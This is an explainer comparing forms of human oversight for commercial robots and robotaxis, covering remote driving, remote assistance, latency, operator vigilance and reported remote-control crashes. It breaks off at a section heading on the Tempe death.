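# Human oversight of commercial robots: teleoperation, supervised autonomy and full autonomy compared

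## The forms of human oversight

Human oversight of commercial robots is the work people do to direct, watch or help robots that carry passengers, move goods through warehouses or deliver meals. The people who do this work are called operators, and they may be on site or remote. Some operators steer a robot throughout its task, while others watch it or respond when it sends a request. A few robots work with no operator assigned to them. These arrangements differ in cost, how many robots one person can serve and how they fail, and companies use overlapping terms for them.

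A delivery robot facing a blocked pavement illustrates the differences. In 2022 a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, photographed a jam of delivery robots that could not get round a pile of discarded electric scooters. According to The Star's *Kicks pranks dog pee the hard life of food delivery robots* (2022), bystanders tried to help by moving the scooters and grew irritated when the robots did not respond. Suppose one robot meets such a pile on its way to a customer.

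Under teleoperation, a remote operator directly controls the robot's motion. For road vehicles, this is usually called remote driving. The operator has been steering by camera since the restaurant, sees the scooters and steers round them. This is harder with latency, the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and its execution. If the connection drops, nobody is steering and the robot has to stop by itself.

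Under continuous supervision, the robot drives itself while an operator, often watching several robots at once, is responsible for noticing trouble. If the operator sees an obstacle, they send the robot another way or take the controls. Any operator input that changes what the robot does is an intervention. An operator looking at another screen may miss the problem, and the outcome then depends on the robot's own sensors. A safety monitor, a person aboard or beside the robot who can stop it or take control, often does the same watching up close.

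In exception handling, no one has to watch the robot until it asks for help. When its software cannot find a path, the robot stops and alerts an operator, who looks through its cameras, tells it how to proceed and disconnects. In *Autonomous Robot Deliveries*, a video from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Toby Snuggs explains that when a tree falls across the sidewalk, robots delivering on the Uber Eats platform stop and alert remote operators, who help them find a way around it. The assistance rate is how often a robot asks for or receives help, per hour, mile or task, and the handling time is how long one request occupies an operator. Both affect the operator ratio, the number of robots in service for each operator on duty.

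Full autonomy means the robot completes its work and handles its own failures with no operator watching or on call. A delivery robot whose path is blocked, for example, can search for a gap, take another street, wait, or carry the meal back. If its software finds no solution, the delivery fails.

### Four questions

Continuous supervision and exception handling are both forms of supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts by itself while an operator can intervene. They differ in who notices trouble. Teleoperation differs from all the other forms in who moves the robot. A robot that still needs people differs from one that does not in what happens when nobody answers a request for help. Who has the final say varies even between robots with the same form of oversight.

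| Form | Who moves the robot? | Who notices trouble? | Who has the final say? | What if nobody answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator | The operator | Usually the operator, though onboard braking may override a command | The robot loses its commands and has to stop |
| Continuous supervision | The robot, until the operator steps in | The operator, sometimes helped by the robot's alerts | Usually the operator | The robot carries on, possibly into an obstacle it has not detected |
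| Exception handling | The robot, or an operator for a short stretch | The robot | Depends on the design | The robot waits in a safe state |
| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot | The robot, within limits its makers set | No one is on call, so the robot must resolve the failure or abandon the task |

Watching for trouble and being available to respond to an alert are different jobs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference for road vehicles, usually cited as J3016, calls the second state receptivity. Its example is a fire alarm, since a person who hears the alarm need not have been monitoring it. Exception handling needs only receptive operators, so one operator can serve many robots, but it depends on the operator receiving an alert when a robot needs help.

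Either the human or the automated system can have the final say. Under J3016, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed. According to the 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 sidewalk robots, a robot overrides a remote supervisor's command and stops if the command unintentionally puts it at risk of collision. The driving system in Waymo's robotaxis can likewise use or reject a remote person's suggestions, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

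If nobody answers a robot's request for help, the robot uses its fallback, which is what it does by itself when it cannot continue. For a road vehicle, the resulting safe state is called a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle may pull off the road or stop in its lane, depending on what has failed and where.

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and robotaxi companies most often cite Level 4. A Level 4 system does all of the driving and reaches a minimal risk condition when necessary, without anyone having to supervise it or respond. It does so only under set conditions, such as in one district, on certain roads or in fair weather.

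A Level 4 vehicle may therefore stop safely and then need advice before it can move on, so Level 4 falls short of full autonomy. However, if a vehicle relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback, J3016 classes the system as Level 3.

### Driving and advising

J3016 uses the "dynamic driving task" to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Remote driving means performing any part of the task, or of the fallback, in real time without being at the vehicle's own controls. Distance does not matter, so a person who stands next to a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself is a remote driver, as is a person who does the same from the back seat.

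Remote assistance is exception handling for road vehicles. A remote person gives information or advice when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, while the system keeps performing the whole driving task. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

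The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, based a procedure on this definition in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The vehicle collects sensor data and requests help when it meets a situation beyond the system's design capabilities. The assistant responds with guidance but never controls the vehicle directly. The document also lists situations that could trigger a request and makes suggestions on training. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* recounts its example of a lane blocked by construction equipment, with temporary lines leading onto the shoulder. Traffic rules normally forbid driving on the shoulder, so the vehicle requests confirmation. The assistant checks the images and agrees, and the vehicle follows the lines by itself.

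The consortium also distinguishes assistance from dispatching, customer support and remote monitoring. It classes assistance as not safety-critical because assistants are not there to spot danger and intervene. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent requests for assistance are therefore a concern for economies of scale, not safety. The danger, he said, is a vehicle that "is driving confused without realizing it" and sends no request.

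From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a remote operator is advising a vehicle or driving it. In letters to robotaxi companies, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that the difference between operating a vehicle and issuing specific directives to its software "can be difficult to discern" in practice. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on where the vehicle's software processes the operator's input. Driving software first senses its surroundings, then plans a manoeuvre and a path, then acts by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The test classifies input as assistance if it enters at the sensing or planning stage, and as driving if it goes straight to the acting stage.

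Under this test, the operator's equipment does not show which form of oversight is in use. Suppose a vehicle has stopped for a shadow that its software mistakes for an obstacle. A remote operator with a steering wheel and pedals might steer as if to go around the shadow or straight on, and the software could use the movement only as information about what lies ahead. The vehicle would still drive itself, so this is assistance. An engineer who can inspect the software can apply the test precisely, but it is less useful to a passenger or a police officer, who cannot see how the vehicle used the operator's input.

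It also shows a weakness in describing assistance as not safety-critical. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant who declares an area drivable may cause the system to ignore an object it had already detected. The assistant can then no longer rely on the system to avoid a collision there, and they hold that the assistant must watch until the vehicle is back within its design conditions.

Several other terms remain in dispute:

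- "Teleoperation" is, for some researchers, any remote operation, including advice. Others reserve it for direct control, the narrower sense adopted above, and J3016 avoids the word because the literature defines it inconsistently.
- "Remote" has no agreed distance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, requires a remote driver to be beyond line of sight, which would exclude the person with the key fob.
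- "Remote assistance" is broader in Britain, where the BSI vocabulary includes information for passengers and other road users.
- "Event-based remote driving" means that an operator drives for a short stretch at the vehicle's request and then hands back. It is teleoperation as a way of resolving an exception.
- "Remote monitoring" is a third category in many papers, beside driving and assistance. Shi and colleagues reject it as a separate form because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and how to react.

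Their objection to monitoring applies less to continuous supervision, where the person watching must also intervene when needed. Continuous supervision also requires staff for every hour the robots run, even when nothing goes wrong, which is reason enough for a company to treat it separately. The terms may change again, since ISO has marked its counterpart to J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

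### Noticing a problem and solving it

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called directing a machine without controlling its every movement "supervisory control", an idea that predates robotaxis. A machine with its own sensors, motors and computer makes decisions over short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes direct control or reprograms it. Much of the early work concerned the seabed, where divers were reaching their limits. In the late 1970s, an experimental arm at MIT let an operator store the steps for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, start them with one button, and regain control at any point by pulling the control stick.

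*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea robots, and its ten levels of automation became the best-known scale in the field. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

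A single scale of this kind measures how much the machine does, but not which parts. To correct this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot may be good at detecting a problem and poor at working out what to do about it, or the reverse.

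An event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows the first combination. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It detected the problem and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

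Two crashes in Chicago that March went differently. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. A Serve robot went through the glass of a bus shelter after three of its sensors failed at once. A robot cannot request help with an obstacle it has not detected. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. The glass was hard to detect in dull light, and a remote operator had decided to take the robot round a post by way of the shelter.

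All three machines would fall in the middle of a scale from manual to autonomous, but they need different fixes. Better sensors would not have helped in Austin, because the vehicle had already stopped. An assistant who waited for requests would not have saved the first shelter by being more careful.

J3016 states that the SAE levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication either, although people often read them that way. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a level based on its design intent, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively.

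### Mixed forms and loose words

One robot can pass through several of these forms in a day. Serve Robotics' robots start from a depot, and remote supervisors follow the fleet by video. On some stretches no supervisor oversees a robot's movement, so one person can cover several deliveries. Supervisors help at road crossings or when a robot cannot get through. If a robot is damaged or its battery is too low to return, a nearby employee goes out to it. The company describes its robots as capable of Level 4 autonomy, but this is accurate for at most part of the day, and J3016 defines the term for motor vehicles on roads.

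Other companies use the same words for different jobs. Waymo's remote assistance staff do not drive vehicles or monitor them continuously. Starship's *What happens when a person who is blind* describes a "remote assistant" who can take control of a stopped robot and navigate it, which would count as remote driving under J3016. Starship's descriptions of monitoring also vary. Its safety page describes the robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant", whereas *Robots rolling around the community* describes a robot that sends an alert when it needs a person, which is exception handling.

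The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion. J3016 avoids it because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it. In the ASME video, Snuggs says that remote operators are "always monitoring" the robots and that the robots operate "over 99 percent autonomously". Both statements can be true if the percentage describes how rarely operators intervene, since operators may watch the robots all day even if they rarely need to step in.

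## Teleoperation: moving the robot from a distance

Every movement of a teleoperated robot depends on a remote operator and a communication link. Some companies use teleoperation only to rescue a stuck vehicle. Others, such as those that rent out remotely driven cars or sell humanoids for the home, use it for the robot's regular work.

### The control loop

Each cycle starts at the robot's cameras. At 20 frames a second, a camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds (ms), so a pedestrian who steps out just after one picture does not appear until the next. An onboard computer then compresses the video to fit the mobile network's capacity. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites an average capacity of 3 to 8 megabits a second on 4G. Heavier compression needs less capacity but removes detail, and the paper cites an experiment in which operators reacted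 more slowly once the picture became poor enough.

The network capacity a vehicle needs depends on what the operator has to see. Neumeier (2019), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, set a minimum of 3 megabits a second, enough for three cameras at a low resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, estimated that several high-definition streams with laser-scanner data need 20 to 80 megabits a second. Commands need far less capacity; Neumeier allowed a quarter of a megabit a second for a steering command every 10 ms.

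At the other end, a workstation decodes the video and displays it. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) calls the time from camera to monitor "glass latency". The operator looks, decides and moves a steering wheel, a pedal or a hand controller. The command then crosses the network to the robot, where software may check it against a speed limit or the distance to the nearest obstacle. Finally the motors or brakes respond, adding a delay the paper calls actuator latency, and the next picture shows the operator the result.

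Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a glass latency of 150 to 200 ms for one research system on 4G. Network delay also varies a good deal, and averaged 82 ms in one set of American city drives that they cite, while another source recorded values up to 358 ms. The vehicle's own machinery can be slower than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test with a real car in which the lag between a steering command and the car's response was usually low but reached 750 ms. The paper therefore rates the system as safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph).

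### How far the robot travels before it responds

Suppose an operator has to brake for a pedestrian. The picture takes 200 ms to reach the screen, the operator takes one second to notice and press the pedal, and the command takes another 200 ms to arrive and apply the brakes. These are round figures for illustration, and the one second assumes the operator is paying attention.

| Stage | Time | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
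|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the screen | 200 ms | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 2.7 m |
| The operator notices and reacts | 1,000 ms | 0.9 m | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |
| The command arrives and the brakes begin to act | 200 ms | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 2.7 m |
| Total before the vehicle slows | 1,400 ms | 1.3 m | 6.3 m | 18.8 m |

Braking at a firm 5 metres per second squared adds 18 metres to the stopping distance from 30 mph, 2 metres from 10 mph and less than 10 centimetres from 2 mph. Driving more slowly therefore shortens the stopping distance much more than a faster network does. Halving both technical delays would save 2.7 metres at 30 mph, whereas slowing to 10 mph would save more than 28 metres, including braking.

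The operator's reaction time is the largest part of the total delay, and it can grow. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that remote drivers who had been given something to read reacted 5.3 seconds later on average. In that time, a vehicle travels 24 metres at 10 mph and 71 metres at 30 mph. Someone who is already steering has little chance to read, so the finding matters most for operators who wait until a vehicle needs them.

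Delay also leads operators to steer too far. The operator turns the wheel, sees no effect, turns it further, and then has to correct back. If an operator steers from left to right and back every two seconds, a 0.4-second delay puts them a fifth of a cycle behind. A one-second delay would put them half a cycle behind, so each correction would arrive when the vehicle had already swung the other way, making the swing larger. Slowing down and steering more gently both help. A predictive display, which draws the vehicle where it should be by now, can also help, but Hardin, Salvini and colleagues write in *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* that most companies do not seem to use such methods.

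### How much delay a driver can manage

A 2019 simulator study does not support a single delay limit for all remote driving, although people often name 300 ms as the point at which it becomes dangerous. That figure comes largely from work published that year. Neumeier set a maximum of 250 ms in his 2019 requirements but called 300 ms tolerable. In the simulator study, he and his colleagues tested 28 people with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 150 ms made no significant difference, while 300 ms clearly worsened driving, especially on a course marked out with pylons. In simpler or slower tasks, however, drivers often coped with 300 ms.

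Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, tested the accepted limits on delay with 114 people in three simulator experiments. Participants drove through a town and along faster country roads at delays between 74 and 289 ms, facing hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Of the 88 who were not told about the delays, only three mentioned a lag, and two of those three raced cars online. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. In two of the experiments, people felt less in control at the longest delay, but their measured driving hardly changed.

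The same researchers report a fourth experiment, in which 18 people drove a real vehicle round a test track from a remote station with delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed a problem at the longest delay, and preliminary results showed a significant rise in mental demand and effort. The track had no other traffic. In the simulators, people met the same hazards on every lap and some admitted braking in advance, which may have hidden some of the harm from delay.

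A delay that nobody notices can still affect steering. *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* (2023) describes a simulator study in which 72 people followed another vehicle round a curve, responded when it braked suddenly and then drove on a highway. With a delay of 250 ms, they swerved more than at 50 ms and kept a less steady distance from the vehicle in front. They also crashed 20% more often, though this could be due to chance. There was no significant change at 150 ms.

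Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delays well beyond these, partly because their simulator itself took 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement. Even their shortest delay therefore exceeded the supposed limit. They added 100 or 300 ms to it and varied the video quality. The 25 participants, most of them from a university, encountered construction sites, rolling obstacles and pedestrians while driving at an average of roughly 23 km/h. With the longer delay, they reversed the steering more often, but their average speed did not fall significantly. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a more than sevenfold rise.

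The researchers also suggest using heart rate to detect overload before driving gets worse. Their evidence is doubtful, because their table shows a faster heart rate alongside longer gaps between beats.

With slower machines, delay often makes tasks take longer. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a small mobile robot first slowed down and first lost accuracy when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. Beyond about 400 ms they slowed no further, and the paper treats this as the point where caution no longer compensates for the delay.

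Researchers disagree about whether an unsteady delay is worse than a long one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites work in which operators coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones, which makes sense because a driver can learn to steer ahead of a constant lag. Neumeier's simulator study found no consistent harm from variation, but a simulator running on one computer leaves out the moments when a moving vehicle switches between phone masts or enters a dead spot. Working remote drivers told Hardin and colleagues that, on current networks, the vehicle's maximum speed should adjust automatically to connection quality.

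### What the camera leaves out

Even with a perfect network, driving remotely would differ from driving inside the vehicle. *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison. The same 20 people drove a 2009 Toyota Prius from inside and from a remote station, which had three screens, sound from the car, and a 5G connection with a round-trip delay of roughly 100 to 400 ms. Speeds stayed at or below 11 km/h.

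At this speed, beginners followed the lane about as well from the remote station as from the car. When driving remotely, they stopped further short of a line and left more room round an obstacle, but most of these differences were under 10%. However, they rated their workload about 70% higher when driving remotely, and their awareness of the situation was more than 30% higher in the car.

The researchers also tried to restore the feel of motion with a moving seat platform. It helped participants sense the road surface but did not significantly improve their driving, so the researchers suggest that a simpler, cheaper station may be enough for slow work. At 11 km/h there is little acceleration to feel, so the result may not hold for faster driving.

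Experienced remote drivers describe similar losses. Hardin and colleagues surveyed 16 people at five companies whose main job was remote driving, and interviewed four. Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the vehicle as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. The drivers had trouble judging depth from a flat picture, and judging speed without feeling the vehicle accelerate. T-junctions were difficult because they could not lean forward to look round the corner. Opinions on sound from the vehicle were mixed, though three drivers found it useful, and it can help drivers notice an approaching ambulance. One driver described feeling "completely disempowered" when the connection failed, even though the vehicle's emergency system could bring it to a stop.

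Practice makes up for part of this. Some drivers thought they had adapted to the delay after one or two drives, others after six to eight weeks, and one said the brain needed up to six months. Fatigue seemed to lessen with experience but remained high, and most drivers never drove for more than two hours at a time. All 16 had completed their company's training and driven on real roads, so the survey probably leaves out people who tried the job and could not manage it.

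Varga and Haidegger argue that operators and their equipment now limit teleoperation more than networks do. They write that 5G can meet the requirements of most uses under favourable conditions. They put the acceptable delay at under 50 ms for precise industrial handling and up to 500 ms for robots that help with care. In their small trial, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire, with a delay below 20 ms. Performance still varied strongly with experience, and force feedback helped practised operators but added to beginners' mental load. Their argument is weaker for driving, where their own comparison still lists occasional long delays as a bottleneck.

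Robot arms add the problem of touch. A person holding a glass feels it begin to slip and grips harder, but a remote operator may have to judge this from a picture. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, writes that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they "move slowly and overcorrect". Rudin runs Flexion, a company that sells another way of training robots, and he gives no measurements. Varga and Haidegger left task speed for future work. Neither source shows how much slower a remotely operated arm is than a person doing the same job by hand. The small differences in the Prius experiment cannot be used as an estimate, because the car was driven at a jogging pace and did not have to grip anything.

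### Rescuing stuck robotaxis

A rescue by remote driving involves a handover at the start and another at the end. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, found no published account of the process and asked nine experts to develop one. During the first handover, the operator must make sense of a scene they did not see develop. One driver whom Hardin and colleagues interviewed could not imagine changing drivers while the vehicle was moving, because a new driver needs time to get their bearings.

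Several American companies avoid the handover. Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey's office in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, likewise gives its remote staff no access to the controls. Waymo has built one narrow tool for a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the vehicle to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

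Tesla goes further, telling the senator in its letter of 26 March 2026 that its remote operators may take direct control of a robotaxi in rare cases, after exhausting every other option. They can do so only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph. The letter also lists a stricter condition, that direct control begins from a standstill. Before accepting any command, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health, and it limits acceleration. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed vehicle promptly, without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

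These limits fit the arithmetic above. Starting from a standstill gives the operator time to look round, and at 10 mph a vehicle travels about 6 metres before the brakes act, compared with 19 metres at 30 mph. But 6 metres is still longer than the car, and much longer than the gap to a kerb or fence in a tight spot.

Tesla has reported three crashes under remote control to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The company kept its crash narratives confidential until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* sets out what they describe:

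- In July 2025 in Austin, a robotaxi would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 in Houston, a robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While the remote operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph.

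Neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash damaged only property. It was the first crash in which Tesla formally recorded a remote driver, among 22 reports on its automated vehicles up to mid-June.

All three speeds were within the cap that Tesla described to the senator. A cap of 10 mph limits the damage but does not stop an operator from hitting things. Delay may have contributed in Austin, but it is a less likely explanation for Houston, where the car would have moved little more than a metre in the time the whole control loop takes, and the operator apparently could not see the stump. Having a safety monitor aboard did not prevent either Austin crash.

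Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because a successful rescue produces no crash report. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control or how far they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate or tell whether remote driving is more dangerous than sending someone to fetch the car.

### Rental cars driven from an office

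In some rental services, an operator remotely drives an empty car to the customer, who then drives it themselves. When the customer has finished, an operator remotely drives it away. The customer does not have to find a parking space, and the company does not need self-driving software.

*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) names the German start-up Vay and another start-up, Fernride, as companies that already had business models based on direct control. Herger (2026), in *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*, published footage of a Vay car in Las Vegas on 5 September 2026. The footage shows that Vay still had a car on the road there, but not how many cars it runs or how many people rent them.

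Keeping the car empty while an operator drives it has advantages beyond price. A crash would not injure a passenger, though it could still injure pedestrians and other drivers. Schippers and colleagues also cite evidence that remote driving makes people in the vehicle more prone to motion sickness. These empty cars travel faster than a robotaxi that Tesla's operators are moving out of trouble. The drivers in Hardin and colleagues' survey, nearly all of whom operated passenger cars, normally drove at under 35 mph and said they could keep up with city traffic. On the time budget above, a car at 35 mph covers about 22 metres before its brakes act.

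The drivers said they compensated for this by driving more defensively than they would from inside a car. They also wanted to know the local streets in advance, including junctions with poor visibility and places with patchy connection. One recalled a pedestrian who mistook the car for an autonomous one and jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, which it did. Their accounts show that skilled people can do this work on public roads, but interviews don't measure how often they crash.

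Teleoperation is less demanding at low speeds in closed areas. Schippers and colleagues note that companies are gradually adopting remote driving in car parks, logistics hubs and industrial zones. Fewer members of the public use these places, and a vehicle that stops there when its connection fails is less likely to hold up traffic.

### Humanoids in the home

The best-known home robot that relies on teleoperation is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. Mielnik expected it to reach American homes towards the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. By October it was on sale, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according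 to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра.

Latency matters less for a home robot than for a vehicle on the road. A robot folding laundry covers little ground in half a second, and Varga and Haidegger regard such a delay as acceptable for much care work. Grip is a bigger concern. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's hands as having touch sensors and force control, and says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Force control can help even when a person is operating the robot, because a hand that limits its own grip can protect a wine glass without waiting for the operator to see it crack.

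The operator also sees into the home through the humanoid's cameras, which may show a bedroom, the post on the table or a visiting child, whereas a remotely driven car films a public street. Mielnik reports doubts about users' privacy for this reason. Before letting such a robot in, a buyer would need to know who can start a session, whether the household must approve it, which rooms and faces the operator can see, and what the company records, since companies also use these sessions as training data.

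It is hard to tell from promotional videos how much of a humanoid's work people do. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, checked ten videos by robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None was labelled as showing a robot steered by a person. The sample is tiny, and because the site recorded only labels, an unlabelled robot may well have been acting by itself. A customer comparing NEO with a cleaner would find it useful to know what share of chores the robot finishes with no operator connected and how long each chore takes.

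## Continuous supervision: watching for trouble

An operator on continuous supervision may spend most of a shift just watching, whereas a teleoperator is busy whenever the robot moves. *Attune* (2026), a paper on measuring robot operators' attention, describes people immersed in camera feeds for long stretches. The supervisor has to notice when the robot is about to make a mistake, which happens rarely, and stop the robot in time.

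### From noticing to acting

The supervisor must first be looking in the right place, then notice something, work out what it is, decide whether to step in, and act. In a car, they must also steady the vehicle after taking over. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of drivers resuming control, points out that a fast reaction can still end in abrupt braking or a swerve.

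Deciding whether to brake is harder for a supervisor than for a driver. A driver who sees a pedestrian step out brakes, but a supervisor has good reason to expect that the robot will brake, and waiting to find out uses up the time needed to stop.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, cite evidence that people can detect a hazard in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of road video, but they allow 1.5 to 2 seconds for a driver to perceive a hazard, understand it and respond.

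Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph towards a pedestrian 45 metres away, and its software has not recognised the pedestrian. The car needs 18 metres to stop with firm braking, so it must start braking within the first 27 metres, which it covers in 2 seconds.

| Supervisor | Time before the brakes act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the driver's seat, watching the road | 1.5 to 2 seconds | Stops with between 7 metres and almost nothing to spare |
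| In the driver's seat, looking away for the first second | 2.5 to 3 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at 18 to 26 mph |
| Remote, watching only this vehicle, with 0.4 seconds of technical delay | 1.9 to 2.4 seconds | Stops just short, or hits the pedestrian at up to 16 mph |

In this example, one second of inattention does more harm than the network.

### Why attention fades

Vigilance is psychologists' term for the ability to keep watching for rare events. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces research on it to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. People detected fewer signals the longer they watched. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

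Automated driving has a similar effect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, and their only task was to watch for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. McWilliams and Ward also describe an hour-long study on a real highway, in which 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

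The 20 studies in the review do not all agree. Drivers' responses did not consistently slow when they had to tell two kinds of signal apart, perhaps because the signals kept them alert. Some researchers blame fatigue from doing too little, others blame mind-wandering, and several think both contribute. Participants in the 2018 simulator study found monitoring demanding and stressful, whereas drivers in other studies often rated automated driving as less work than manual driving. These findings may be compatible, since people can find it hard to concentrate on an easy job.

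People also watch less closely when a machine is usually right, which is called automation complacency. It differs from a lapse of vigilance because the person may stop trying to watch. In Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), the psychologist Pat DeLucia suggests that people get used to the car driving and become complacent. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

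Even people looking straight at a scene miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. Kosovicheva and her colleagues showed 16 people road clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. The participants' miss rate was more than twice as high when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in half. They could see the hazards about equally well in both cases, but were less willing to report one when hazards were rare. In further experiments, the effect persisted when people could correct their answers and when they were warned about it in advance.

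The effect depended largely on telling participants whether each answer was right. Robot supervisors often get similar feedback, because they can soon see when a stop was unnecessary. A follow-up, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that people were less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare, however dangerous it was.

People are also slower to notice things that are rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes a driving simulator experiment in which people looked for both buses and motorcycles. They spotted motorcycles from 51 metres farther away when motorcycles were common, which at 60 km/h gives a driver about three more seconds to react.

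Supervision can therefore become harder as a robot improves, though the robot may still become safer overall. Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor misses 10% of them, or 10 errors. If the improved robot makes 10 errors a year and the supervisor now misses 25%, that is only two or three missed errors. But the company would be wrong to assume that its supervisor still catches 90% of errors.

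A supervisor who looks away also loses situation awareness, which means perceiving a scene, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The supervisor can see the scene again as soon as they look back, but does not know where a cyclist came from or what the robot was about to do. According to *Attune*, how a robot presents its autonomy affects a remote operator's awareness, and poor interfaces can direct attention to the wrong place.

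### The death in Tempe

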